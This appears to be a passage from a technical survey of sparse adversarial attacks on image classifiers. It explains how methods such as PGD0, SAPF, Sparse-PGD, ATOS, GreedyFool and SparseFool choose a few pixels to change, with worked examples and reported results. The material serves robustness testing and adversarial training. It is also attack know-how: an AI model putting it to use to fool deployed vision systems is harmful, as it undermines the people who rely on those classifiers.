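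The training schedule may also have mattered. The fixed version of EGS-TSSA lowered its coefficient for the last three epochs, whereas GPG and TSAA raised theirs, so the fixed version may already have had some of the benefit that the other two got from a falling λ.

### Keeping the k highest mask scores

The program could switch on the k pixels with the highest mask scores, instead of every pixel with a score above 0.5. Each image would then have at most k changed pixels, though some could have fewer.

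An attacker could enforce the pixel budget after training by trimming only the masks that exceed it. This could not lower any generator's result in the budget comparison, because every perturbation over the limit already counts as a failure there. Each trimmed perturbation that still fooled a model would add a success.

We don't know how many would still work. The rounding term in TSAA's loss pushes mask scores towards 0 or 1, so small differences among scores near 1 may not reliably show which pixels matter. TSAA's success rate on the source model also fell by two-thirds when it learned with a soft mask and rounded it only afterwards.

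Selecting the top k during training would make more sense, but a hard ranking gives almost no gradient. If the lowest selected score is 0.62 and the next score is 0.58, raising the 0.58 to 0.61 leaves the selection unchanged, while raising it to 0.63 swaps one pixel for the other. The generator therefore can't learn from the attack loss which way to move the scores.

*Few pixels attacks with generative model* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by learning the locations from a different task. Its generator has two decoders. One proposes the changes, and the other learns to reconstruct the image. The generator applies the changes at the k locations where the reconstruction decoder's output is highest. Li, Pan and colleagues expect these locations to follow the outline of the object, where changes should be harder to see. However, the hard selection gives the reconstruction decoder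 no direct signal about which locations would fool the classifier.

They set k to 5 on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing, and to 15 on CIFAR-10, where the measured average was 14.9. They seem to be counting colour values, although they call them pixels. Their table lists about 3,053 changes for a dense attack on CIFAR-10, whose images have only 1,024 pixels. A limit of 15 values could therefore affect from 5 to 15 pixels.

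The attack was fast but weak when it didn't have access to the target model. Li and colleagues trained a small "shadow model" to imitate the target's outputs, then trained the generator against it. With 15 changed values, this lowered a ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 15%, from 84% to about 71%. OnePixel, which uses an evolutionary search to choose pixels for each image, lowered it by 8% with the same number of changes. The result depended heavily on the shadow model. On VGG-16, accuracy fell by 19% with a trained shadow model and by 4% with an untrained one.

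When the generator trained directly against the ResNet and could change 84 values, it lowered accuracy by 75%, compared with 84% for OnePixel. It took 0.0005 seconds per image, while OnePixel took 7 seconds. A generator can therefore be fast while changing a fixed number of values, at least on 32×32-pixel images.

EGS-TSSA also uses a top-k rule, but it counts blocks of the image instead of pixels. Ming and colleagues first limited the number of blocks with a second penalty, then replaced it with an exact count, which left one fewer coefficient to tune. The ranking comes from the source model's activation map, so, as in the work of Li and colleagues, it doesn't have to be learned from the attack loss.

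A generator could learn the ranking from the attack itself by using a hard selection to make the perturbation and a soft one to compute the gradient. *Fast LapSum* (Antczak, Książek and colleagues, 2026) provides a fast way to do this. It turns each score z into a soft value σ((z − b)/t), where σ is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and t controls how gradual the rise is. It sets the threshold b so that the soft values add up to exactly k.

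The table shows an example with four pixels, k = 2 and t = 1, so b = 0.5. The fourth column lists assumed values for how much switching on each pixel would lower the attack loss.

| Score | Hard mask | Soft value | Benefit of switching on | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.89 | 1.0 | +0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.2 | −0.11 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.9 | +0.11 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.1 | −0.05 |

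The changes to the scores add up to zero because the soft values must keep the same total. A score rises if its pixel helps more than a weighted average of all the pixels, which is 0.55 here, and scores near the threshold change most. After a few steps, the pixel that started with score 0 replaces the one that started with score 1, and the mask never selects more than two pixels.

The method would be fast enough for training a generator. On a data-centre GPU, it ranks a million scores in about a millisecond, and a 224×224 image has only 50,176, one per pixel. But Antczak and colleagues use it to optimise each image separately, not to train a generator.

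A generator would still be trained with the gradient of a soft mask that the attack doesn't use. The straight-through estimator creates a similar mismatch, and using it made TSAA change more pixels and succeed less often. A top-k rule would prevent the extra pixels, but the generator might still learn to choose the wrong ones.

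## How does direct optimisation fix the number of changed pixels?

A direct attack can check how many pixels it has changed at every step and undo any changes beyond a budget of k pixels. PGD0, by Croce and Hein, does this by resetting all but k pixels to their original colours after each gradient step. SAPF, by Fan and colleagues, includes the pixel count in the optimisation problem as an equation. Sparse-PGD, by Zhong and Liu, scores every pixel and changes only the k highest-scoring ones.

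### Resetting all but k pixels

PGD0 repeats two operations:

1. It takes a gradient step, y = x′ + η∇L/‖∇L‖₁, where x′ is the current image and L the loss. Because of the division by the ℓ1 norm, the step size η is the total change across all colour values.
2. It replaces y with the closest image that differs from the original x in at most k pixels and keeps every value between 0 and 1.

Finding the closest permitted image sounds as hard as finding the best k pixels, but it only takes a sort. Closeness here means squared distance, and each pixel adds its own share to that distance. For each pixel, the program clips the values in y to the valid range, which gives z, and computes

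gain = Σ(y − x)² − Σ(y − z)²,

where the sums run over the pixel's three channels. The first sum is the pixel's share of the distance if it returns to its original colour, and the second is its share if it keeps the clipped colour. The program keeps the k pixels with the largest gains and resets the rest.

The table shows the first step on an image of six grey pixels, with k = 2, η = 2 and gradient (6, −3, 1, 4, −4, 2).

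| Pixel | Original | Step | After the step | Clipped | Gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | +0.6 | 1.55 | 1.00 | 0.058 | 0.95 (reset) |
| B | 0.50 | −0.3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.090 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.20 | +0.1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.010 | 0.20 (reset) |
| D | 0.60 | +0.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.160 | 1.00 |
| E | 0.10 | −0.4 | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.070 | 0.10 (reset) |
| F | 0.40 | +0.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.040 | 0.40 (reset) |

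Pixel A has the largest gradient, but its value can rise by only 0.05 before it turns white. If the program ignored clipping, it would calculate a gain of 0.36 for A and choose it as one of the two pixels to change.

The projection is exact, but it measures how far a pixel has moved rather than how much that movement worsens the classifier's prediction. Pixels kept in one step therefore have an advantage in the next. If the gradient stays the same, the second step takes B to −0.1 and D to 1.4, and their gains rise to 0.35 and 0.48 because they include the change from the first step. The other four pixels start from their original values and have the same small gains. To replace B, pixel F would have to move by about 0.6 in a single step, three times as far as it does. Zhong and Liu observe that PGD0 tends to get stuck with a poor set of pixels, and this may be one reason why.

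Larger steps shrink this advantage. Suppose a grey pixel can move by b in the direction of its gradient, and the step length a is larger than b. Its gain is 2ab − b² if it starts from its original value and 2ab + b² if an earlier step already took it to the limit. When a is large, both are close to 2ab, so the program ranks pixels by gradient times available room, which is the right score for a linear loss. Zhong and Liu ran PGD0 with η at about 471. On a 32×32 colour image, that averages 0.15 per colour value, and the values with the largest gradients move much further.

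The same projection can enforce other limits at the same time. For a magnitude bound of 0.1, the program clips pixel A to between 0.85 and 1 and pixel B to between 0.4 and 0.6. For Croce and Hein's texture bound on colour images, the program finds the single number, shared by a pixel's three channels, that best matches the colours after the gradient step. It clips this number to the permitted range and then computes the gain as before.

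### Writing the count into the problem

SAPF splits the perturbation into sizes r and a mask m, as many sparse attacks do, but its mask has one entry for every colour value instead of one for every pixel. For an image with N colour values, it tries to solve

minimise ‖r ⊙ m‖₂² + c · L(x + r ⊙ m), with Σm = k and every entry of m equal to 0 or 1.

The loss L falls as the model gives the chosen wrong class a higher probability. The first term keeps the changes small, and c sets the weight of L relative to that term. The program tries up to six values of c to find a suitable one.

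Gradient descent can't adjust an entry that must be either 0 or 1. Fan and colleagues therefore replace that condition with two others, which they take from earlier work on integer problems:

- the box: every entry of m lies between 0 and 1;
- the sphere: Σ(m − ½)² = N/4.

Every entry in the box lies between 0 and 1, so its squared difference from ½ is at most ¼. The N squared differences add up to N/4 only if each is exactly ¼, which means that every entry is 0 or 1. With two entries, the box is a square and the sphere is a circle that meets it only at its four corners. The condition Σm = k then leaves only the corners with exactly k ones.

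This rewriting doesn't make the best mask any easier to identify. Its advantage is that a program can satisfy either condition on its own with a simple formula. ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, uses this by giving each condition its own copy of the mask and gradually forcing the copies to agree:

1. With m fixed, update r by gradient descent.
2. Set the box copy Y₁ to m + Z₁/ρ₁, clipped to between 0 and 1.
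3. Set the sphere copy Y₂ to ½ + (√N/2) · a/‖a‖₂, where a = m + Z₂/ρ₂ − ½. This moves the point straight outwards or inwards from the centre until it lies on the sphere.
4. With r fixed, update m by gradient descent on the original objective plus Z₁·(m − Y₁) + (ρ₁/2)‖m − Y₁‖₂², the same two terms for Y₂, and z₃(Σm − k) + (ρ₃/2)(Σm − k)².
5. Add ρ₁(m − Y₁) to Z₁, ρ₂(m − Y₂) to Z₂ and ρ₃(Σm − k) to z₃.

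The variables Z₁, Z₂ and z₃ accumulate past violations, so the longer m violates a condition, the more strongly they push m towards satisfying it. The program also raises the three ρ values by 1% at a time, up to fixed maximums.

If m = (0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2), with k = 2 and no accumulated violations, the entries add up to 2 and lie inside the box, so only the sphere condition fails. The sphere copy is about (1.17, 0.72, 0.28, −0.17), which pulls the two larger entries up and the two smaller ones down. The box condition keeps every entry between 0 and 1, and the sum condition keeps the total at 2. The attack loss also pulls on each entry, so an entry below ½ can still end at 1 if changing that colour value helps the attack enough.

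The attack starts with every mask entry at 1 and every change at 0, which gives all colour values the same chance. It isn't guaranteed to converge, because gradient descent solves the problems for r and m only approximately. Fan and colleagues report that it always converged in their experiments, but convergence doesn't mean it found the best set of colour values.

### How sparse SAPF's results are

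Fan and colleagues tested SAPF on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, and on 100 ImageNet images, targeting nine random wrong classes for each. Every attack succeeded. On average, SAPF changed 539 of 3,072 colour values (18%) on CIFAR-10 and 56,218 of 268,203 (21%) on ImageNet.

Because k counts colour values, these figures give only a range for the number of changed pixels. On CIFAR-10, 539 values could belong to between 180 and 539 pixels, and the upper figure is more than half of the image. On ImageNet, 56,218 values could belong to between about 18,700 and 56,218 of the 89,401 pixels.

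The counts are high because Fan and colleagues first ran C&W-ℓ0, an older attack that gradually stops changing the values that contribute least, and used its average count as a guide for the other attacks. This let them compare the sizes of the perturbations at similar counts. SAPF can work with far smaller budgets, as the tests with k as low as 20 and 100 showed. The table gives averages over all the target classes. StrAttack is an earlier attack that also uses ADMM and favours changes in groups.

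| Attack | CIFAR-10: success | Values changed | ℓ2 norm | ImageNet: success | Values changed | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W-ℓ0 | 100% | 603 | 0.81 | 100% | 70,885 | 1.12 |
| StrAttack | 100% | 543 | 0.52 | 100% | 58,581 | 0.97 |
| PGD0 with a magnitude bound | 98.6% | 555 | 1.17 | 95.6% | 56,919 | 4.51 |
| SAPF | 100% | 539 | 0.44 | 100% | 56,218 | 0.72 |

SAPF's perturbations had the smallest ℓ2 norm of the four methods, 17% below StrAttack's on CIFAR-10 and 26% below on ImageNet. The gap to PGD0 is much larger, but the comparison is unfair because PGD0 maximises the loss within its limits and doesn't minimise the size of the changes. PGD0 also limits the number of changed pixels, not individual values. Its 555 values correspond to 185 pixels with all three channels changed, while SAPF's 539 values could be spread over up to 539 pixels.

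The averages come from more than one value of k. On CIFAR-10, SAPF changed 387 values when the target was the easiest of the nine classes and 471 when it was the hardest.

### Ranking pixels by an adjustable score

Sparse-PGD counts pixels, and it never has to wait for a mask to become binary. It stores a size r for every colour value and a score s for every pixel, both random at first, and repeats these steps until the model errs or the attack reaches its maximum number of iterations:

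1. Set the mask m to 1 at the k pixels with the highest scores and to 0 elsewhere.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + r ⊙ m.
3. Move every entry of r by a fixed amount α in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, then clip it so that x + r stays between 0 and 1.
4. Move the scores by β · h/‖h‖₂, where h is their estimated gradient.

In the unrestricted attack, α is a quarter of the full colour range, so a value can go from black to white in four steps.

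The score gradient has to be estimated, because a small change in a score usually doesn't change which pixels are in the top k. Zhong and Liu compute it as if each pixel's mask value were σ(s), where σ is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. This makes h the product of three factors: the loss gradient, the proposed change r, and the slope of σ at s. A pixel's score therefore rises if its proposed change would increase the loss, even while the pixel is switched off. If h is almost zero, the scores have reached the flat ends of the curve, and the program doesn't update them.

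There are two ways to compute the gradient for r. The projected gradient multiplies the loss gradient by the hard mask m, so it is zero at every pixel that is off. The unprojected gradient multiplies it by σ(s), which is never exactly zero. Since the update uses only the gradient's sign, σ(s) does not affect the step size. Both gradients therefore update r identically at the k active pixels, but only the unprojected one also updates r at the pixels that are off.

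The next table shows one iteration on four grey pixels with k = 2 and α = 0.25.

| Pixel | Score | Mask | Loss gradient | Proposed change r | Push on the score (h) | r after a projected step | r after an unprojected step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1 | +2 | +0.30 | +0.12 | +0.55 | +0.55 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | −0.20 | +0.05 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | +4 | −0.40 | −0.38 | −0.40 | −0.15 |
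| D | −1.0 | 0 | −3 | −0.10 | +0.06 | −0.10 | −0.35 |

Pixel C has the largest gradient, but its score falls because its proposed change has the wrong sign. With the projected gradient, the proposed change stays at −0.40 while C is off, so the score keeps falling. With the unprojected gradient, the proposed change moves to −0.15 and then to +0.10. If the loss gradient hasn't changed by then, C's score starts to rise.

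The unprojected gradient thus helps the attack find new pixels to change, and it gives them a useful colour before they join the perturbation. But it adjusts those colours using gradients from an image in which the pixels haven't changed, so the adjustments may be wrong for a large change. The projected gradient adjusts only pixels that are already in the perturbation, so it is better suited to refining a set that already works fairly well.

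Neither version is always stronger. With 20 pixels on CIFAR-10, a model trained against ℓ∞ attacks had a robust accuracy of 9.0% under the projected version and 15.6% under the unprojected one. For a model trained against ℓ2 attacks, the figures were 9.1% and 8.5%. Zhong and Liu therefore use both versions when they test a model.

### When the mask is redrawn

The scores can keep changing without altering which pixels are in the top k. If the mask stays the same for three iterations in a row and the model still classifies the image correctly, Sparse-PGD replaces all the scores with new random ones. It keeps r, so the new mask starts with the colours the attack has already found.

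Frequent redrawing suits long attacks, which ran for up to 10,000 iterations in the main tests. In adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images, the attack runs for only 20 iterations per image. Here Zhong and Liu wait for ten unchanged iterations before redrawing, so the attack spends more of its time improving one mask.

They also added the parts of the attack one at a time, using the projected gradient, a budget of 20 pixels and a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ1 attacks:

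| Version | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD0 without restarts | 49.4% |
| Separate sizes and mask | 58.0% |
| Adjustable scores added | 33.9% |
| Random redrawing added | 18.1% |

On its own, splitting the perturbation into sizes and a mask weakened the attack. Adding adjustable scores lowered robust accuracy by 24 points, and adding redrawing lowered it by another 16. The size of each drop may depend on the order of the additions, and the test covers a single model.

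### Does a fixed budget waste pixels?

An attack with a fixed budget of k pixels usually changes all k, even when changing a few would be enough to make the model misclassify the image. Croce and Hein noticed this when they compared two attacks under their texture bound. Their version of PGD always changed k pixels. CornerSearch, their slower attack that tests single-pixel changes and combines the promising ones, mostly changed only a few, which made its changes harder to spot. Sparse-PGD stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image, which saves time but doesn't reduce the number of changed pixels, because the attack changes k pixels from the first iteration.

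Heshmati and colleagues also consider it a drawback that the attacker must specify k. To measure a model's robustness at different values of k, a tester must run PGD0 separately for each value, whereas a single run of CornerSearch covers them all.

A fixed budget suits a tester who wants to know how often an attacker could succeed by changing at most ten pixels, and who doesn't need to know whether three would have been enough. Repeating the attack with different budgets can also take little computation. Croce and Hein tested ten budgets with 20 iterations and ten random restarts each, or at most 2,000 iterations per image.

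The other reason to accept the waste is adversarial training, which needs an attack on every batch of images. Training on PGD0 raised a CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy against ten-pixel CornerSearch attacks from 2% to 46%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 88% to 82%. Zhong and Liu train with larger pixel budgets than they use in testing, for example 1,200 pixels in training and 200 in testing on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

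These replies don't help an attacker who wants a perturbation that is hard to see, because every unnecessary pixel makes it more visible. An attack that looks for the smallest sufficient number of pixels is a better choice for this purpose.

### Budgets for groups and patches

A pixel budget limits how many pixels change but does not restrict where they are in the image. Physical damage, in contrast, such as a sticker or a broken row of a screen, affects neighbouring pixels together.

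Fan and colleagues extend SAPF by dividing the image into regions and adding the ℓ2 norm of each region's part of the mask to the objective. If nine mask entries are 1, the penalty is √9 = 3 when all nine are in one region and 9 when each is in a different region. The penalty therefore tends to concentrate the changes in a few regions. The number of changed colour values stays at k, but the number of regions has no fixed limit and depends on the weight of the penalty.

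In the example pictures, with 350 regions that follow areas of similar colour, the changes were more concentrated on the object. The changes also became larger, because the penalty can rule out colour values that the attack would otherwise have used.

Sparse-PGD directly limits the number of groups of changed pixels. The attacker chooses a shape, such as a 3×3 patch, a whole row or a star, and the program scores each position where the shape could go. A 32×32 image has 30 × 30 = 900 positions for a 3×3 patch. The program selects the k highest-scoring positions and sets the mask to 1 at every pixel that the shape covers in at least one of them. To update each position's score, it adds up the mask gradients of the pixels the shape would cover there. With a 1×1 shape, this is the ordinary pixel attack.

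If shapes overlap, there can be more stamps than are needed to cover the same pixels. For example, three 3×3 patches in the same rows that start at columns 1, 2 and 4 cover columns 1 to 6, but the first and third alone would cover them. Finding the smallest number of stamps that covers the pixels is hard in general, so Zhong and Liu limit the number of stamps used. The smallest number can't exceed this, so it is within the budget too. With fewer than five 3×3 patches on CIFAR-10, they found that the two counts were within about 5% of each other.

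Restricting the attack to adjacent pixels barely protects an ordinary classifier. A CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 1.0% when the projected version of the attack could change one row of 32 pixels, and to 1.7% when it could change one 5×5 patch. Training against scattered pixels gives only partial protection from patches. A model trained this way kept 27% accuracy under the 5×5 patch attack, compared with 56% for a model trained against such patches.

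Adding a magnitude bound turns the shape into a faint watermark, and its area then matters more. Zhong and Liu tested two shapes on the 100-class ImageNet subset, where the model's normal accuracy was 83%. These are the results for the projected version:

| Shape | Pixels | Accuracy at a bound of 8/255 | Accuracy at a bound of 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 208 | 47.2% | 9.0% |
| Letter "A" | 1,747 | 3.8% | 2.2% |

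The circle needs strong changes to work well, whereas the letter succeeds with weak ones because it covers eight times as many pixels.

ATOS (Attack Through Overlapping Sparsity), by Heshmati and colleagues, does not use a budget. It adds a smooth approximation of the number of changed groups to the attack loss. Each group contributes 1 − exp(−q/(2τ²)), where q is the sum of its squared changes and τ sets how small a change must be to contribute almost nothing. The table shows this contribution for a group with a single changed value.

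| Size of the change | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.118 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 1.000 |
| 0.005 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.118 |

When τ is large, the penalty behaves like a squared ℓ2 norm, which is easy to optimise, and when τ is small, it is close to a true count. ATOS starts with a large τ and halves it every 200 iterations. At the end, it rounds the image to whole colour levels, which erases the tiny changes that remain.

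The choice of groups determines what the attack counts. A group can be one colour value, the three channels of one pixel, or an overlapping window. On CIFAR-10, the windows are 4×4 pixels and start one pixel apart, so one changed pixel away from the edge affects 16 of them. Two changed pixels far apart affect 32 windows, but two neighbours affect only 20, so clustered changes add less to the count.

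Heshmati and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, ATOS converges to a point where small adjustments no longer improve the loss. This is a stronger guarantee than SAPF has, but the solution may not change the fewest pixels possible. The number of changed pixels also varies from image to image and depends on the weight of the penalty, much as a generator's density depends on its sparsity coefficient.

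The next table gives average numbers of changed pixels in untargeted attacks. GSE is another recent attack that groups its changes.

| Model | PGD0 | ATOS, single pixels | GSE, groups | ATOS, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 6 | 29 | 15 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 393 | 98 | 558 | 666 |
| ViT-S/16 (a transformer), ImageNet | 170 | 211 | 374 | 860 |

Heshmati and colleagues write that their pixel attack consistently changes the fewest pixels, except where a rival attack failed on some images. But PGD0 changed fewer on the transformer and still fooled it on every image. When the target was the class that the model considered least likely, ATOS clearly did better, changing an average of 501 pixels on the transformer compared with 2,966 for PGD0. These averages may make PGD0 look worse than it is. The researchers relaxed each attack's settings for images it had failed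 on, which for PGD0 presumably meant a larger k, so its average depends on which pixel budgets they tried.

Grouping reduces the spread of the changes but needs many more pixels. On ResNet-152, ATOS changed 98 pixels when it counted them individually and 666 when it counted windows. Heshmati and colleagues measured the spread by counting the 8×8 windows that contain at least one changed pixel. On the same network, ATOS affected 998 windows and GSE 1,392, although ATOS changed more pixels.

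## How do attacks look for the fewest pixels that suffice?

A minimum-count attack changes pixels until the model misclassifies the image, then tries to get the same result with fewer. The number of changed pixels isn't set in advance and varies widely between images. Dong and colleagues found that when GreedyFool could change colours over their full range, 43% of ImageNet images needed at most 20 changed pixels, while 5% needed more than 200. The median was 27 and the mean was 62.

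No attack can try every set of pixels, so these attacks take shortcuts. Some add pixels one by one, and others start with all of them and remove the least useful. Still others simplify the classifier or replace the pixel count with something easier to optimise. The counts they report are upper limits, because finding an attack that changes 27 pixels doesn't rule out one that changes only 26.

### Adding pixels until the model errs

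The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) is an early example of adding pixels. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, designed it to make a classifier output a chosen wrong class. For each pixel, it computes α, the rate at which the chosen class's score rises as the pixel gets brighter, and β, the same rate summed over all the other classes. Brightening a pixel helps if α is positive and β is negative, and the pixel's saliency is then α × |β|.

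Few single pixels have both a positive α and a negative β, so JSMA searches for pairs. Suppose one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and another has α = −0.5 and β = −6. Each fails one condition, but together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, which gives a saliency of about 26.6. JSMA turns both pixels of the best pair white, removes them from the search and recomputes the rates. It never restores a pixel, so a poor early choice still adds to the final number of changed pixels.

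Papernot and colleagues took 30,000 MNIST images and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other digits, changing at most 112 of its 784 pixels. They succeeded 97.1% of the time and changed an average of 32 pixels in the successful images. A version that darkened pixels instead of brightening them succeeded only 64.7% of the time.

JSMA's search over pairs of pixels is too slow for large images. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) estimated that each step would take 2³⁶ operations, or about 69 billion, for a 299×299 colour image. They also found that JSMA succeeds far less often if it considers only single pixels.

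GreedyFool ranks single pixels by the size of their gradients, weighted by its distortion map, so each ranking takes only one pass forwards and one pass backwards through the model. It repeats three steps until the model errs:

1. Compute the gradient of the attack loss at the current altered image.
2. Add the unselected pixel with the largest weighted gradient.
3. Move all the selected pixels, including those from earlier rounds, along the new gradient.

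The third step lets the attack correct the colour of a pixel it chose early, but the pixel stays selected. With a magnitude bound below 128 levels, GreedyFool adds one pixel in the first round, two in the second and so on, reaching 210 pixels after 20 rounds. This is faster, but the attack is more likely to select unnecessary pixels because it chooses many pixels from a single gradient.

### Removing pixels that aren't needed

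GreedyFool's second stage removes some of these unnecessary pixels. It restores the original colour of the pixel with the smallest change. It then rescales the remaining perturbation to a range of strengths, up to the magnitude bound, and tests the resulting images in one batch. If any of them still fools the model, the attack keeps the one with the weakest perturbation. Otherwise, it reapplies the pixel's change, marks the pixel as necessary and tries the one with the next smallest change.

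Carlini and Wagner rely on removal alone. Their ℓ0 attack starts with permission to change every pixel and repeats these steps:

1. Run an ℓ2 attack on the permitted pixels. It minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f falls as the chosen class's score rises relative to the others.
2. Compute g, the gradient of f at the adversarial image, and estimate each pixel's contribution as −g·δ, the amount by which its change lowered f.
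3. Freeze the pixel with the smallest contribution at its original colour.

The attack stops when step 1 fails and returns the last adversarial example it found. It chooses c by starting with a very low value, such as 0.0001, and doubling it until the ℓ2 attack succeeds. The printed formula for step 3 has the opposite sign and would freeze the most useful pixel, but the explanation beside it makes clear that the least useful pixel should be frozen.

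The two attacks may remove pixels in a different order, as in this example:

| Pixel | Size of the change | Fall in f per unit of change | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.30 | 2.0 | 0.60 |

GreedyFool tries to remove B because its change is the smallest, while the ℓ0 attack freezes A because its change contributes least to the attack. When Carlini and Wagner ranked pixels by the size of the change instead, their attack needed 1.5 times as many pixels. The ranking may matter less for GreedyFool because it tries other pixels after a failed removal, while the ℓ0 attack stops at its first failure, even if it could have frozen another pixel.

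Removal is slow because the ℓ2 attack has to run again after each pixel is removed. Carlini and Wagner save time by starting each run from the previous solution. Their attack still took two to ten times as long as their optimised version of JSMA, but it changed far fewer pixels. For an average target class, it changed 16 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, compared with at least 45 and 58 for JSMA. On ImageNet, where JSMA could not run, it changed 48 pixels when any misclassification counted as success, 410 for an average target class and 5,200 for the class that the model considered least likely.

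In tests by Fan and colleagues, the same attack changed far more pixels, an average of at least 201 on CIFAR-10. Different networks may explain part of the gap. The stopping rule may also contribute, since an ℓ2 attack that fails early, for instance because it has too few iterations, leaves many unnecessary pixels unfrozen.

### Treating the decision boundary as flat

SparseFool, by Modas and colleagues, simplifies the classifier. The decision boundary is the surface that separates the images a model puts in one class from those it puts in another. Near a typical image this surface is almost flat, so SparseFool replaces it with a plane. It finds the plane in two steps:

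1. DeepFool, a fast ℓ2 attack, finds a nearby point x_B on the boundary.
2. The gradient of the wrong class's score at x_B, minus that of the original class's score, gives the direction w in which the plane faces.

SparseFool then looks for the perturbation with the smallest ℓ1 norm that reaches the plane while keeping every colour value in its valid range. As with an ℓ1 budget on a linear loss, it first changes the entry with the largest weight in w, and moves to the next largest only if that entry reaches its limit before the image reaches the plane.

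For the four-value image (0.95, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), suppose w is (4, 3, 1, 0.5) and the plane is 0.85 away, measured as the sum of each change times its weight.

| Step | Entry | Change needed | Change possible | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0.213 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 2 | Second | 0.217 | 0.217 | 0 |

The result changes two entries by a total of 0.267. Raising only the second entry by 0.283 would also have reached the plane. SparseFool finds the smallest total change, which doesn't always change the fewest entries.

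An ℓ1 attack has to include the valid range of pixel values as a constraint from the start, because clipping the values afterwards can undo the attack. Modas and colleagues found that clipping at each iteration didn't help either.

Because the real boundary curves, the altered image may reach the plane without crossing the boundary. SparseFool then fits a new plane and continues from the altered image. It can also aim for a plane some distance beyond the boundary, which makes it faster and more reliable but changes more pixels.

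Modas and colleagues compared SparseFool with JSMA and the evolutionary search OnePixel. They started OnePixel with a budget of one pixel and raised it until the attack succeeded. The table gives the median share of pixels changed and the average time per image.

| Dataset and network | SparseFool | JSMA | OnePixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 1.66% (0.14 s) | 4.85% (0.66 s) | 9.43% (310 s) |
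| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 1.07% (0.34 s) | 2.25% (6.3 s) | 0.15% (103 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1.27% (0.69 s) | 3.91% (8.7 s) | 0.20% (167 s) |

On CIFAR-10, SparseFool changed about 11 to 13 pixels, while OnePixel typically needed only one or two. Modas and colleagues accept changing more pixels to gain speed, and note that their solution is often not the sparsest. On ImageNet, SparseFool changed 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels in 5 to 10 seconds and fooled all four networks every time. The choice of pixels and colours matters, because setting a similar number of randomly chosen colour values to 0 or 255 fooled the same networks on only 10% to 18% of images.

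### Putting a price on each changed pixel

Another approach adds a penalty ρ for every changed pixel to the attack loss, then lowers ρ until the attack works. The best solution changes no pixels when ρ is high, and changes more as ρ falls. Methods that solve a series of gradually changing problems like this are often called homotopy or continuation methods.

*A Modified Exact Penalty Approach for General Constrained ℓ0-Sparse Optimization Problems* (Kanzow and Weiß, 2025) uses this approach in a small test on MNIST. The test starts with ρ = 10 and lowers it by 10% at a time until the model's prediction changes.

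Even with a perfect solver, adding a penalty ρ for each changed pixel can miss the smallest count. Suppose the lowest possible attack loss is 10 with no changes, 9 with one pixel and 4 with two, and that the model errs when the loss is below 9.5. One pixel is enough, but the totals with the penalty are 10, 9 + ρ and 4 + 2ρ. Changing nothing is best when ρ is above 3, and changing two pixels is best when it is below 3, so no penalty makes one pixel best. Kanzow and Weiß point out that, in general, every solution for some penalty is also the best for its own pixel count, but some pixel counts are never the best for any penalty.

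The pixel count still jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a pixel changes, so gradient methods can't handle it directly. Kanzow and Weiß pair each entry of δ with a variable y, which can't be negative and must be 0 if that entry is nonzero. They then replace the penalty on changed pixels with a smooth function of the y values, such as the sum of ρy(y − 2) over all entries. Each term is 0 at y = 0 and has its minimum, −ρ, at y = 1. For δ = (0.4, 0, 0), the first y must be 0, and the best value for the other two is 1. The terms add up to −2ρ, and adding the constant 3ρ gives ρ, the penalty for one changed pixel.

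This new problem has the same solutions as the original one. Its only difficult part is the rule that, at every entry, either δ or y must be zero. The solver replaces this rule with a penalty for breaking it and raises the penalty's weight until the rule holds almost exactly. The penalty is called "exact" because a large enough finite weight leaves the solutions unchanged.

The test compared this method with hard thresholding on 100 training images. Hard thresholding takes a gradient step and then sets every value below a cutoff to zero. Unlike soft-thresholding, it leaves the larger values unchanged.

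| Method | Average number of changed pixels |
|---|---|
| Exact penalty, spectral gradient solver | about 11 |
| Hard thresholding | about 17 |
| Exact penalty, proximal gradient solver | about 29 |

The best and worst results both came from the penalty method, with different solvers, so the choice of solver mattered more than the choice between the penalty and hard thresholding. Hard thresholding was much faster. The test didn't compare the penalty method with JSMA, SparseFool or any other established attack.

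### A smooth stand-in for the count

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth function and delete small changes as the attack runs. Their attack counts colour values, not pixels. For an image with d values, it minimises

L(x + δ) + (1/d) · Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

Each term of the sum is 0 for an unchanged value and close to 1 for a large change. The loss L is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, plus 1, while the model is right, and 0 once it errs. The smooth count divided by d is always below 1, so every successful perturbation has a lower total than every failed one. The attack therefore needs no coefficient like Carlini and Wagner's c to balance success against sparsity.

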